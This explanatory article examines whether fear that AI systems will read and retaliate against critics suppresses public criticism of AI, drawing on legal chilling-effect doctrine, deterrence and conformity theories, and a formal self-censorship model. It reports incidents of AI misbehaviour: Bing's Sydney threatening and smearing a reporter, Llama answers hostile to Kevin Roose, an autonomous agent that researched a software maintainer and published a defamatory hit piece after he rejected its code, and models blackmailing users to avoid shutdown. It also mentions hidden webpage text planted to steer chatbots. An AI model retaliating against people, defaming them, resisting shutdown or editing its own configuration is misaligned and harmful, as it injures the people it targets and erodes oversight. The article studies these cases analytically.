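# Measuring whether fear of AI systems suppresses public criticism and discussion of AI risk

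## The worry that AI systems will read and remember criticism

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from text on the web, and many also search the web while they work, so public criticism of AI can reach the systems themselves. Some people say they hold back because they expect a present or future model to read their words and treat them worse for it. Lawyers and social scientists call this a chilling effect, which occurs when people refrain from lawful speech or reading because they expect to be watched, judged or punished. If the fear is common, public debate is losing some criticism of AI companies and some warnings about AI risk. This loss is hard to measure because unpublished posts can't be counted.

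An early account of the fear dates from February 2023, when Microsoft opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to its first users. The chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney, and transcripts of its stranger conversations spread quickly. On LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI risk, a user named Yitz admitted to typing tweets critical of Sydney and then deleting them, and to feeling nervous about publishing even the admission.

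Yitz had never used Sydney. The fear came from other people's transcripts, in which the chatbot appeared to have steady opinions and seemed to get upset when a user showed it what its critics had written online. Yitz didn't want to anger it, and worried more vaguely that some later AI might act on the record. Yitz deleted the tweets despite thinking the fear made no sense. An AI with good aims would not mind people discussing bad ones, Yitz reasoned, and an AI with bad aims and enough power would doom everybody, whatever they had tweeted. Yitz was not unusually easy to manipulate, having once won money as the gatekeeper in a role-play where the other player, as a captive AI, tries to persuade the gatekeeper to release it. Yitz called the result a chilling effect and doubted that it was unique to one person.

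One commenter replied that retaliation was too unlikely, and would do too little harm, to justify self-censorship, but thought the possibility that an AI search engine might be biased against particular users deserved some attention. Yitz's reasoning doesn't account for this possibility, because a system could treat someone unfairly without being able to kill everyone. The same commenter predicted that few people would be affected unless cases of AI retaliation became public. Another said that plenty of people on Reddit already described the fear, and objected on principle to appeasing a machine, however unlikely or likely retaliation was. A third pointed out that if an AI killed everyone, its critics would fare no worse than anyone else. One reader reported no anxiety, only an awareness that retaliation was possible, which weighed a little against speaking, so a survey that asked people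 whether they were afraid would miss that reader.

The condition in the prediction has since been met at least once, when an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by taking actions) attacked Scott Shambaugh, a software maintainer who had refused its work. The worry has also reached AI researchers. In June 2026 Tom McGrath of Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, remarked, perhaps in jest, that he should stop posting unkind things about Claude. The remark is poor evidence that anyone stopped posting, but it does suggest that McGrath expected his readers to be familiar with the worry.

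### How public text reaches an AI system

Whether the worry is reasonable depends partly on how public text reaches a model. It can do so through training, retrieval, or agents that research a person, and these routes differ considerably in what information they keep about an author.

To build a training corpus, a developer copies web pages in bulk with programs called crawlers, filters them, and adds other material such as books and code. The model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text, and after each batch the training procedure slightly adjusts billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions. Further training on examples of good and bad answers then shapes how the model behaves. The finished model retains tendencies, such as connecting certain names with certain subjects, but has no archive of the corpus to consult. It can still repeat some passages nearly word for word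 if the corpus contained many copies of them. Tech Policy Press' *The Risks of the Observer Effect from Being Watched by AI* makes the broad claim that every post, like or comment on social media has probably helped to train models that millions use.

Most authors have little effect on what AI systems learn, and a tweet that appeared once and drew no replies will have almost none. Kevin Roose, a New York Times journalist, is the well-known exception. His unsettling conversation with Sydney went viral and many outlets covered it. Longreads recounts that chatbots later responded to his name with coolness or outright hostility. Roose thought the systems had learned to associate him with a prominent chatbot's demise. If he is right, they probably learned much of this from other people's articles about him, so deleting his own would not have prevented it.

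People who write a lot can also be recognized by their style. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who has published an enormous amount, reports in *You Should Write More Online* that models can identify his anonymous comments and imitate his prose. His experience means that a pseudonym protects the most prolific writers less than it used to, but it is little evidence about people who post only now and then.

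In retrieval, the system runs a search when a user asks a question and copies the pages it finds into the text the model uses to write its answer. The model doesn't need to have learned those pages in training, so a single obscure post can turn up in full, with its author's name and date, if somebody asks about that author. This was the situation in the transcripts that frightened Yitz, where users had given Sydney the writings of its critics. The model keeps nothing afterwards unless the product stores notes between conversations. Deleting a post can prevent its retrieval, at least where no archive has a copy, but it has no effect on a model that has already trained on the post.

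An agent can run many such searches in sequence. Given a name, it can look for the person's accounts, read years of posts, compare writing styles and save its notes in a file. It can then use those notes to send an email or publish a page. The notes form a dossier that remains after the conversation ends and can be passed to other systems or people.

Judging people on their old posts is already cheap. In *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight*, Karpathy (2025), a co-founder of OpenAI, described doing this for a programmers' forum. He took the 30 front-page articles from each day of December 2015. For each of the 930 discussions, a script sent the article and full comment thread to ChatGPT 5.1 Thinking, with instructions to say what had happened since and to grade each named commenter from A+ to F. Writing the code took about three hours with an AI's help. The run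 took about an hour and cost about $58, or six cents a discussion. Karpathy then published a ranking of the commenters by average grade, *Hall of Fame*, in which the leader has 3.83 over 25 grades.

The model graded commenters on foresight, and none lost marks for disliking AI. Karpathy also ran a fixed script, so no agent decided to look anyone up. But a new paragraph of instructions would be enough to change what the model judges. Karpathy concluded that people behave as if obscurity protected them, and that cheap machine reading will end this protection. He advised people to be good, because future models are watching, "or humans using them might be". The human users deserve more attention than they get. An employer or government with a grudge could already run the same script, and a writer who worries about that is afraid of people rather than of AI systems.

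*Should you be posting on the open internet*, a LessWrong post from January 2026, describes a fear that extends beyond criticism of AI: that AIs will mine anyone's public writing, on any subject, for weaknesses and use them for persuasion, extortion or impersonation. The post's own counterarguments include the serious harm to public discussion if people stopped posting, and the possibility that it may already be too late for those who have posted for years. One reply suggests passing outgoing messages through a trusted AI that would paraphrase away clues to the writer's psychology. Another argues that people have always been selective about what they write in public, so it is reasonable to become a little more selective but an overreaction to stop posting entirely.

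### Roko's basilisk

People who describe the fear often mention Roko's basilisk, and some of Yitz's commenters used "basilisked" as a verb. *Roko's basilisk*, an article on the AI Alignment Forum, gives the history. In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko argued that a powerful and otherwise benevolent future AI might punish people who had known about risks to humanity's survival and had not given everything they could to reduce them. The punishment could not change what those people had done, so it could only work as a threat that they foresaw. Under causal decision theory, the standard account, an agent weighs only what its action will cause, so the AI would have no reason to punish anyone for the past. Roko relied instead on timeless decision theory, a proposal by LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which an agent also takes account of others who are accurately predicting its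 choice. Two such agents can cooperate without meeting, and Roko thought that a later one could blackmail an earlier one in the same way. Most LessWrong users rejected this, because the AI would do best if people believed the threat and it then didn't carry it out. Yudkowsky added that nobody on Earth knows enough about such an AI to be open to its blackmail. The argument is named after the mythical reptile that kills with a glance, because hearing it was supposed to put the hearer in danger.

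The present worry doesn't depend on the reasoning behind Roko's basilisk. Someone writes a post, the post is stored, and a later system finds it and treats its author worse. This could happen without any strategy or reason to carry out a threat. A bias picked up from the training corpus would be enough, just as a hiring program can mark down applicants from one postcode without having any motive. The people at risk also differ, because Roko's AI punishes those who failed to help, while Yitz feared punishment for speaking. Refuting the basilisk is fairly easy, but it doesn't address the newer fear. Whether that fear is justified depends on how AI systems actually treat their critics, which researchers can check.

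The reaction to Roko's post shows how a frightening story and a famous ban can make a rare fear look common, which could mislead anyone estimating how many people are afraid. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the topic for several years. Outsiders took the ban as proof that LessWrong's members believed the argument, and journalists repeated the claim with no other evidence. Roko had mentioned one person with nightmares, and Gwern, who knew the community, reported that only a few members took the idea very seriously.

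### What "chilling effect" means

The metaphor of "chilled" speech comes from American free-speech law. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Wieman v. Updegraff* (1952) concerned an Oklahoma oath that barred people from state jobs for having belonged to a listed "subversive" organisation, even if they had known nothing of its purposes. Justice Felix Frankfurter worried that teachers who had joined nothing would see what happened to others and grow careful. He wrote that such a law had "an unmistakable tendency to chill that free play of the spirit" which teachers should cultivate.

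The US Supreme Court developed its chilling-effect doctrine in the 1960s, and the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Chilling Effect* traces it through the loyalty-oath and anti-communist cases. The case closest to the present subject is Lamont v. Postmaster General (1965). A regulation required people who wanted communist literature by post to sign up for it. Although there was no penalty for signing up, the court struck the regulation down because people who wanted the material would be afraid to put their names on a government list.

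The US Supreme Court then grew sceptical of lawsuits based on a chilling effect alone. In Laird v. Tatum (1972), anti-war activists objected to army files on political protesters, and the majority held that a "subjective chill" was "not an adequate substitute for a claim of specific present objective harm" (quoted in *Chill*, a 2026 article in the Texas Law Review). The court reached the same conclusion in Clapper v. Amnesty International, about lawyers and journalists who avoided calls that the government might be intercepting. Yet it let a film exhibitor sue when an official label of "political propaganda" threatened his reputation and his chances of re-election. *Chill* finds no consistent test in these rulings. It also argues, against Clapper, that the threat of surveillance made the plaintiffs hold back whether or not anybody was listening to their calls, a point that applies well beyond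 law.

The First Amendment restrains governments, so it gives nobody a claim against a chatbot, but the arguments made under it carry over. The majority in Laird reasoned that the plaintiffs plainly weren't chilled, since they had put their names to a lawsuit. One could say the same of Yitz, who did publish. It isn't a good argument in either case, because a person can make one complaint publicly and withhold ten others. But it does point to a real difficulty with first-person reports, which come from people whom the fear did not fully silence.

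Legal scholars have mostly followed Frederick Schauer's 1978 account, in which fear of punishment deters people from doing something lawful. Penney (2022), in *Understanding Chilling Effects*, calls this account narrow and empirically weak. He argues that people who feel watched mostly conform, so they keep talking but say what they think is acceptable. Critics of AI who feel watched would then still post about a model, but add a compliment, drop its name or turn an accusation into a question. "Self-censorship" is the better term for this range of behavior because it covers softening and disguising criticism as well as withholding it.

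### The case for writing more

Gwern thinks silence is worse than publishing, though he grants that publishing exposes a writer to identification. He argues that people who write nothing leave their values and preferences out of the systems that may shape the future. He would pay to have his site in training corpora, and he publishes heavily annotated code so that later models will suit his needs. He also says that current models contain a "Gwern" persona, a kind of mentor, which another observer of models traces to his early, sympathetic writing about GPT-3. He thinks cautious people are going silent because the threats are visible now and the rewards come later. His essay also cites Sydney and Roose as an example of what careless writing can do.

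In *Writing For The AIs*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, doubts the value of writing to influence AI models. He accepts that a chatbot does some good when it sends people to his old posts, but expects models to write equally good summaries themselves within a few years. He also doubts that arguments in the training data will persuade models. He expects companies to train models to be neutral on sensitive subjects such as religion, and this later training to outweigh anything he wrote. Without that training, his essay would still be a tiny fraction of the text a model learns from, and a superintelligence that thought the question through for itself would get far beyond it. He finds the idea of helping an AI simulate him creepy. He hates AI imitations of his style and isn't sure he should be shaping his descendants' tastes.

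His point about later training should partly reassure a nervous critic. If one essay can't make a model religious, one hostile post is unlikely to make it vindictive. But he is writing about a model's general opinions, not what it associates with one person's name, and a company that trains for neutrality on religion may never have checked for hostility toward a particular journalist. His argument also doesn't cover retrieval, where the model is given the full post.

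Gwern's advice also makes the chilling effect harder to detect. He tells writers to ask whether a text is useful for a model to learn. People who take this advice will publish more, and some of what they write may be kinder to AI than it would otherwise have been. If others are deleting tweets at the same time, the total amount of writing about AI could stay the same while the share that criticizes AI shrinks.

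## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

A count of critical posts is a poor guide to whether fear is suppressing criticism. The count can fall because people have lost interest, and it can rise while frightened people hold back, if others are writing more. The relevant measure is the difference between how much criticism a group wrote and how much the same people would have written over the same period without the fear of being judged by AI (the counterfactual).

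For one person, let Y₁ be the number of critical posts they write in a year while afraid, and Y₀ the number they would write in that year if they weren't. The effect of the fear is Y₁ − Y₀. If it cuts their output from ten posts to seven, the effect is minus three. Researchers can observe only one of these numbers for a given person and year, so they have to estimate the other from other people or other times. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), in *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship*, Penney recalled that researchers once had to ask people what they would have said but for a threat. He thinks traffic data from Wikipedia and Google are an improvement because they show changes in behavior on a large scale. They do show such changes, but they record only what people did, so researchers still have to estimate what people would have done without the threat.

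The size of the effect depends on which researchers the average covers. As an invented example, suppose 5% of AI researchers have the fear and write 40% less criticism because of it. If each of them would otherwise have written as much criticism as their average colleague, the profession's total falls by 2%. If as a group they would otherwise have written 30% of it, the total falls by 12%. A study of the frightened researchers alone would find a 40% drop in both cases, which measures how strongly the fear affects them but overstates how much criticism readers are missing.

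The comparison also has to remove the fear of AI systems and leave everything else unchanged. Someone who fears AI systems may also fear employers, lawsuits and angry strangers, and might stay quiet even if no AI system could read what they wrote.

### Choosing the people, the period and the outcome

Most people would not publish criticism of AI even if they had no fear of AI systems. The average effect of that fear across all adults would therefore be close to zero, even if its effect on a few thousand knowledgeable critics were large. LessWrong users, AI researchers, technology journalists and employees of AI companies are better groups to study, although a result for one group may not hold for another.

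A study of the weeks after a frightening story would detect a panic like the one over Sydney but miss a slow change in habits. A study of several years could detect the slow change, but much else about AI would have changed in that time too. Someone who becomes afraid in 2026 can also delete what they wrote in 2015, so researchers who download old posts today may be missing some that people have already removed out of fear.

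People can also censor themselves in several ways, so a study that counts only deleted posts can miss other self-censorship. In *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure* (2026), participants described how a fictional Reddit user would react on learning that only 20 people in the world matched the details in a post. Some said the user would delete the post, and others said the user would remove identifying details, decide not to post or leave Reddit.

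For critics of AI, the main outcomes to measure are whether they post at all, what tone and topic they choose, whether they use their real names, where they publish, and whether they later delete their posts. A writer might switch from criticizing a named model to discussing regulation in general, or move the same complaint from a public blog to a private group chat, where far fewer people can learn from it.

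Researchers should choose their main outcome before they look at the data. If they test six unrelated outcomes and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 26%.

### Four steps from a post to a penalty

A post can only cost its author something in the way people fear if a system reads it, identifies the author, judges the author adversely and acts on the judgement. The expected cost is the product of these four probabilities and the loss:

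expected cost = P(reads) × P(identifies) × P(judges adversely) × P(acts) × loss

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a writer puts the probabilities at 0.9, 0.8, 0.05 and 0.01, and expects to lose $10,000 if the system acts, perhaps because a hiring program rejects their application. The expected cost is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.01 × $10,000 = $3.60.

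Because the formula multiplies its inputs, modest disagreements about them produce very different answers. A writer who put the chance of an adverse judgement at 0.5 and the chance of action at 0.1 would expect to lose $360. The formula also covers only one system, but a post can stay online for decades, where many systems could read it. If a hundred systems each had an independent 0.00036 chance of causing the harm, the chance that at least one did so would be about 3.5%, and the expected loss, counting the harm only once, would be about $354. The chances probably aren't independent, since developers train on much of the same text, so this overstates the increase.

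Each kind of self-censorship lowers a different term. A pseudonym that cuts the first writer's chance of identification from 0.8 to 0.1 reduces the cost to 45 cents. A gentler tone makes an adverse judgement less likely, and a private chat makes a system less likely to read the complaint. The kind of self-censorship people choose is therefore a clue to what they expect. We would expect someone who mainly fears identification to use a pseudonym and remain as harsh as before.

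An expected cost of $3.60 can be enough to silence someone, because critical writing is what economists call a public good. A warning about a faulty model helps everyone who hears of it, and its author receives very little of the benefit. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a post is worth $2 to its author, after allowing for the trouble of writing it, and one cent to each of 50,000 readers. An author who expects publishing to cost $3.60 will keep quiet, and the readers will lose a benefit worth $500. The same $3.60 would not deter a journalist who earns a salary from criticism. The fear should therefore mostly remove casual criticism, from people who had little to gain by speaking.

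These probabilities are all the writer's own beliefs. A person who wrongly thinks that chatbots keep lists of their enemies will be just as quiet as if it were true. The true probabilities determine whether the fear is reasonable and whether accurate information might dispel it. Researchers can study them by testing how AI systems treat their critics.

### What the theories of chilling predict

The formula belongs to the deterrence tradition, which Schauer (1978) set out for law in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*. He argued that even people who know their speech is lawful must allow for the chance that a court will wrongly find it unlawful. The U.S. Supreme Court had reasoned similarly in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), which concerned an Alabama libel rule that made critics of officials guarantee the truth of every factual claim. The Court held that such critics would "steer far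 wider of the unlawful zone". If deterrence is at work, criticism should fall when any term in the formula rises and recover when that term drops.

Penney objects that people seldom know the law or calculate this way, and he cites a review of research on criminal punishment that found deterrent effects "modest to negligible". This is weaker evidence about speech than he suggests. A thief gives up money by obeying the law, while someone who doesn't post a complaint usually gives up very little, so a weak threat might be enough to deter them. His other evidence is more relevant. Fewer people read Wikipedia's articles on terrorism after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013, although reading them was legal and the news reported no arrests for it. Even so, some readers may have feared ending up on a watchlist, which is a form of deterrence, though not the legal form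 Schauer described.

Penney's alternative, that people who feel watched conform, draws on experiments that the psychologist Muzafer Sherif ran in the 1930s. Sherif asked people in a dark room how far a point of light had moved. The light was still, and people who judged it alone gave varying answers. When they answered aloud in groups of three, their answers converged, and they kept to the group's answer when they were alone again. Penney infers that people who are unsure what to do copy those around them. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2025) develops this into a full theory. Penney told Hendrix that four things strengthen the effect: observation, uncertainty, a personal threat, and the power of whoever is watching. He added that people often conform without noticing. If so, a writer who softened a post could honestly deny being afraid.

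If feeling watched makes people conform rather than deterring them from speaking, criticism of AI may rise instead of fall. On a forum where everybody mocks chatbots, for example, people who feel watched should mock them more. Penney accepts this possibility, since he argues that conformity can also make people more abusive online. But researchers have to decide beforehand whether they expect writers to follow their peers' norms or the norms they imagine an AI has. Otherwise either a rise or a fall in criticism would confirm the theory.

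Penney's survey (2017) is less help in choosing between the theories. Respondents reported that a vague internet law would chill them least, government surveillance more, and a legal threat addressed to them personally most. Penney plotted the results as a "chilling effects curve" that rises with personalization, and Chen (2026), in a *Book review* of his book, singles out the finding that personal threats chill most. But the curve has only three levels of personalization, and a quadratic curve can fit any three averages exactly, so its shape is weak evidence for either theory. The order is more informative, but deterrence predicts it as well, because a personal threat makes punishment more likely. Both theories imply that a story about an agent attacking a named programmer will frighten other programmers more than general news about training corpora.

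In the 1970s, the German opinion researcher Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed that people who think they are in a minority keep quiet to avoid isolation. Their silence makes their view look even rarer, so more people who share it fall silent. She called this the spiral of silence. *Self-censorship and the 'spiral of silence'* (Gibson, 2025) applies the idea to Americans who keep their political opinions to themselves. *Silence and Noise* (Wang, Carpenetti and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 390 survey responses and 20 interviews with social media users. People with larger audiences and less perceived support were less likely to express their opinions, and those who did speak often adjusted them to suit the group. These are associations, so they don't show that a lack of support caused the silence.

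If there is a spiral of silence, a few critics who go quiet out of fear could lead many people who don't fear AI to go quiet too. The most obvious study design, comparing frightened and unafraid members of one forum, would then show little difference, because both groups would have gone quiet. Researchers would have to compare whole communities instead.

In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran described preference falsification, in which people under social pressure publicly profess views they don't hold. He used it to explain why the communist governments of Eastern Europe looked secure until shortly before they fell. His theory predicts a gap between public and private opinion, and sudden change once people discover how many others agree with them. For AI, it matters which private settings a machine can read. Someone who fears only other people will speak freely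 in a confidential chat with a chatbot, while someone who fears AI judgement will be more careful there and complain over dinner instead.

### A watcher that may not exist yet

These theories come from the study of courts, governments and neighbors, but many people who fear AI judgement are thinking of a system that nobody has built.

Fear of an AI system that does not exist yet can still deter a writer. The writer multiplies the expected harm by the chance that the system will ever exist, and perhaps discounts it for being far off. The fear should then last as long as the post stays online, and news that AI progress is speeding up should strengthen it.

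Conformity doesn't need a real observer either. Penney cites experiments in which images of watching eyes changed people's behavior. Penney also cites the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates could never tell whether a guard was looking. But in both cases, people could see something that reminded them they might be watched. A future AI is easy to forget, so if it affects writers through conformity, its influence would probably be strong after a vivid news story and then fade. Writers would also have to guess what a future system would approve of, and their guesses might differ.

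A system that doesn't exist can't shun anyone, so it can't drive a spiral of silence by itself. Fear of it could start one by silencing a few people, and others would then respond to each other. Preference falsification fits least well, because people profess false views to satisfy an audience that can't see their real ones, and a system able to search decades of someone's writing might well detect that their praise began when they became afraid.

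### A mathematical model of self-censorship

Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest (2025), in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*, turned deterrence into a model of a population facing one authority, such as a government, a corporation or a social media platform. Each person wants to express some level of dissent, δ, between 0 and 1, and actually expresses a level a, which can't exceed δ. Their boldness, β, is the weight they give to saying what they want. The authority has a tolerance τ, below which it punishes nothing, a severity ψ and a level of surveillance ν. It notices an act of dissent with probability

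ν + (1 − ν)a

so stronger dissent is easier to notice. When it notices dissent above τ, it imposes either a uniform punishment, ψ, or a proportional one, ψ(a − τ). Each person chooses the a that gives the highest expected value of

β(1 − δ + a) − punishment

People whose desired dissent is within the tolerance say what they like. Under uniform punishment, everyone else either retreats to τ or speaks in full, since a half-measure would still risk the whole penalty. They speak in full if β is greater than (1 − ν)ψ and

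δ > (βτ + νψ) / (β − (1 − ν)ψ)

Under proportional punishment, if surveillance is imperfect, people say everything they want up to the level

½ [τ + (β − νψ) / ((1 − ν)ψ)]

and those who want to say more stop there, or at τ if that is higher.

The two kinds of punishment therefore suppress dissent from different people. With invented values of 0.1 for tolerance, 0.2 for surveillance, 1 for severity and 1.5 for boldness, the uniform threshold is 0.5 and the proportional limit is about 0.86. A mild critic with a desired dissent of 0.4 drops to 0.1 under uniform punishment but expresses the full 0.4 under proportional punishment. Uniform punishment has no effect on a fierce critic with a desired dissent of 1, who drops to about 0.86 under proportional punishment.

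If writers expect an AI to hold mild and harsh criticism against them equally, the mild critics will withdraw and the fierce ones will carry on, so the remaining criticism could be harsher on average than before. A researcher measuring tone could then mistake this effect of fear for proof that nobody was afraid.

Daymude and colleagues then let the authority choose its policy. It dislikes both dissent and having to punish people, so its ideal is to tolerate nothing, see everything and threaten a penalty so severe that everybody keeps silent and nobody has to be punished. This works only if people believe the threat. In a simulation with 100,000 people, the authority started with a moderate policy, changed one setting at random each round and kept the change if it preferred the result. It first relaxed until it tolerated all dissent, at around round 250, because it preferred tolerating dissent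 to punishing most of the population. Then it gradually tightened, and by round 5,000 it had suppressed nearly all dissent. But when the population was bold enough, the authority almost never found a policy that suppressed dissent, and it ended up tolerating almost all of it. Daymude and colleagues conclude that boldness is a population's strongest means of sustaining dissent.

The researchers had no data to test this because, according to Santa Fe Institute's *Boldness is key to avoiding self-censorship, model shows*, no method can predict what people would have done without the authority. They offer examples instead, such as Twitter users in Hong Kong who deleted old posts and avoided politics after a new national security law.

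The part of the model about individuals carries over to AI reasonably well. Its results hold even when people misjudge the authority's settings, so it suits a fear that rests on beliefs. But the model assumes that stronger dissent is easier to notice, which is doubtful for AI because the crawlers that collect training text copy mild and harsh posts alike. If surveillance is perfect and punishment is proportional, people in the model either say all they want or retreat to the tolerance level, with no partial softening. A writer who fears a future AI also has no published rule to stay within. And people in the main model ignore one another, whereas in the conformity and spiral theories they influence one another. When Daymude and colleagues let people drift toward their neighbors' average, the few strong dissenters usually moved toward the cautious majority.

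The simulation's assumptions about the authority fit AI systems poorly. It assumes one ruler that wants less dissent and revises its policy every few days or weeks. Many companies run many AI systems, and an AI model could treat a critic worse because of a pattern in its training text, without any aim of reducing criticism. In the simulation, the authority is tolerant at first because punishing people uses up resources. Judging people already takes few resources, as Karpathy's script showed, and punishing them may take few as well. A system that doesn't exist yet also can't announce a threat or respond to defiance. Bold criticism today may influence companies and governments, but the simulation gives no reason to expect that it would make a future AI more tolerant.

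### What would count against the claim

A testable version of the claim specifies a group, a period, an outcome and a minimum effect size. For example, it could state that AI researchers with public accounts published at least 5% fewer critical posts in 2026 than they would have without fear of being judged by AI systems. The 5% is arbitrary, but without a minimum, no result could count against the claim, because the effect could always be too small to detect.

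For the same reason, failing to find an effect doesn't by itself refute the claim. If a study estimates a 2% fall, with a margin of error from a 20% fall to a 16% rise, it has ruled out very little. A margin from a 4% fall to no change would refute the 5% claim for that group and outcome, though the same researchers might still have softened their tone or moved to private chats.

Researchers could also test the claim by changing the beliefs in the formula. If writers who were convincingly assured that no AI would ever read their text were no more critical than writers who expected one to, fear of AI judgement would be a poor explanation for their restraint. It would also be a poor explanation if people held back just as much on subjects unrelated to AI.

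The claim could be true even if AI systems treat their critics fairly, since people can fear something that never happens. Outspoken critics wouldn't refute it either, because the model predicts that some people will speak out even under a harsh authority. A survey in which nobody admits to the fear is harder to interpret, because under Penney's theory people can conform without knowing it. But those people should still write differently when they learn that an AI will read their words, and if they don't, there is no effect for the theory to explain.

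## Checking how AI systems treat their critics

Four steps lead from a post to a penalty, and the easiest to show is that AI systems read the post. Elon Musk said in October 2025 that Grok, the model made by his company xAI, reads every post on X to decide what to recommend. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) cites his remark as a sign of AI's growing power over public information. The evidence for the later steps is a few well-known incidents and some experiments on related kinds of bias.

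### Hostile chatbots in 2023 and 2024

Sydney was hostile to some people who exposed its faults. After Marvin von Hagen tweeted its rules, Sydney called him a potential threat and told him, "My rules are more important than not harming you". *AI #1*, a roundup of AI news from February 2023, also recounts a conversation with an Associated Press reporter that comes closer to punishment for criticism. Sydney complained about past coverage of its mistakes, denied making them and threatened to expose the reporter for spreading falsehoods. It then compared the reporter to Hitler and claimed to have evidence linking the reporter to a murder in the 1990s.

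Sydney could write threats but had no obvious means of carrying them out, and Microsoft soon limited users to five messages per conversation. Gwern speculated at the time that Microsoft had rushed out an early version of GPT-4 with little or none of the training on human ratings that kept ChatGPT polite. He also speculated that pages from live web searches made Sydney more erratic. If he was right, Sydney is weak evidence about models that had that training.

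Kevin Roose's trouble lasted longer and involved models unconnected to Microsoft. For months, readers sent him screenshots of chatbots' oddly hostile responses about him. Longreads quotes one case in which someone asked a version of Meta's Llama 3, "How do you feel about Kevin Roose these days?" The model produced several bitter paragraphs that ended, "I hate Kevin Roose." Meta released the model more than a year after Sydney.

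A Meta model has no obvious reason to defend a Microsoft product, so this answer fits Roose's theory that models had picked up a bad association with his name. But people rarely send a journalist screenshots of polite answers, so this one may not be typical. The question's wording also suggests a quarrel, which could lead a model to invent one. A better test would have been to ask Llama 3 the same question hundreds of times about Roose and other technology journalists, and compare the answers.

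Roose also changed what chatbots wrote about him by adding text to his website that human visitors couldn't see, as he described in a 2024 New York Times article. The chatbots probably retrieved this text when answering rather than learning it in training. If a few hidden sentences can improve what chatbots write about someone, an enemy could presumably use the same method to make it worse, and the victim might wrongly conclude that the AI bore a grudge.

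### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library that people download about 130 million times a month. In February 2026 an account called MJ Rathbun submitted a small change to make matplotlib run faster. Rathbun was an agent built with OpenClaw, free software that lets people give an AI model a personality and leave it to work across the internet. Matplotlib's policy requires a human who can show they understand any new code, so Shambaugh closed the request.

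The agent researched Scott Shambaugh's coding history and personal information, then published a blog post of about 1,100 words called *Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story*. In it, the agent accused him of prejudice against AI, attributed his decision to insecurity and a wish to protect his "little fiefdom", and presented made-up details as fact. It also linked to the post in the matplotlib discussion. In a second post, the agent advised fighting back and noted that a person's past contributions can be used as a weapon against them. The agent later apologized, but it left the attack online and kept submitting code to other projects.

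In his first account, which appears in AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh called the attack ineffectual but thought it would work today against the right person. He was unusually well prepared, because he already understood such agents, had removed his details from data brokers and had hours free that day to write a reply. He worried that a future employer's chatbot might find the post, side with a fellow AI and report that he was a prejudiced hypocrite.

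The agent's operator then contacted Shambaugh anonymously, and he published the operator's account on his blog, The Shamblog, under the same title. The operator described a social experiment in which the agent was supposed to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work. The operator mostly sent it replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and claimed to have told the agent afterwards only that it should act more professionally. The operator also switched between models from several companies so that no one company could see everything the agent did, which makes it hard to attribute the attack to any one model. The operator never explained why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

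The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, stand its ground when it was right, not let humans or AI bully it, and champion free speech. Other instructions were not to be an "asshole" and not to leak private information. The file didn't direct the agent to attack anyone, and Shambaugh found no sign of a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get a model past its safety training. The agent could edit the file, and the operator didn't know when some of the more combative lines had appeared, so the agent may have written some of them itself.

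Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without its operator's direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. As evidence that the agent acted on its own, he cites its activity records, the AI style of its posts, its apology and the absence of further attacks. However, the operator is anonymous, could have invented the whole story and could message the agent throughout. In support of the possibility that a human was posing as an AI, he mentions that nobody had seen such an attack before, and that a Tsinghua University study attributed 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to humans pretending to be bots.

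His activity records are strong evidence against a human impostor. The Shamblog shows the account working at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and the attack came eight hours in. But an agent that had been ordered to attack would leave the same pattern, so the records do little to separate the 75% explanation from the 20% one. Choosing between them depends largely on the word of the operator, who had an interest in denying responsibility. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Willison (2026) thought an OpenClaw agent might do this unprompted, but pointed out that it is trivial to tell one to do it.

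Even if the agent acted alone, it attacked Shambaugh because he was keeping its code from being accepted, not because he had criticized AI. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) recalls experiments from the year before in which models blackmailed a user to avoid a shutdown, which also wasn't a response to criticism of AI. Software maintainers, editors and forum moderators often stand between an agent and its task, so they have more reason to worry about an attack like this one than people who write essays against AI companies, who usually don't. Still, the Shambaugh case shows critics that an agent with a fairly ordinary configuration can research a named person and publish an attack on them.

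### Critics who use pseudonyms

The agent easily identified Shambaugh, who reviews code under his own name. Most prominent critics of AI also write under their own names, so a system could almost certainly identify them too. Identifying anonymous critics depends on how well a system can connect a post to a person, as models have done with Gwern's comments. Besides writing style, Shambaugh warns that AI could use reused usernames to link a person's accounts.

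A system that searches for the author of a short post among many people will make false matches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it compares an anonymous complaint with 100,000 known writers, identifies the true author 70% of the time and wrongly matches one in 10,000 of the others. Each search will produce about ten false matches, so any one match has only about a 7% chance of being right. More text or a shorter list of suspects would make these odds much better. These errors weaken the case for self-censorship a little, because a person who stays quiet could still be blamed for someone else's post.

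### One user's old transcripts

datawitch (2026), in *Basilisk-lite*, a LessWrong post from November, tried to find out whether newer Claude models hold a grudge. A few people had told datawitch that they avoided using AI because future models might judge them for how they treated current ones. datawitch had sworn at early Claude models, used jailbreaks on them and set them to writing low-grade text for search engines. The transcripts are in an archive that datawitch's current agents can search, and datawitch has occasionally asked Claude models to read them and give an opinion.

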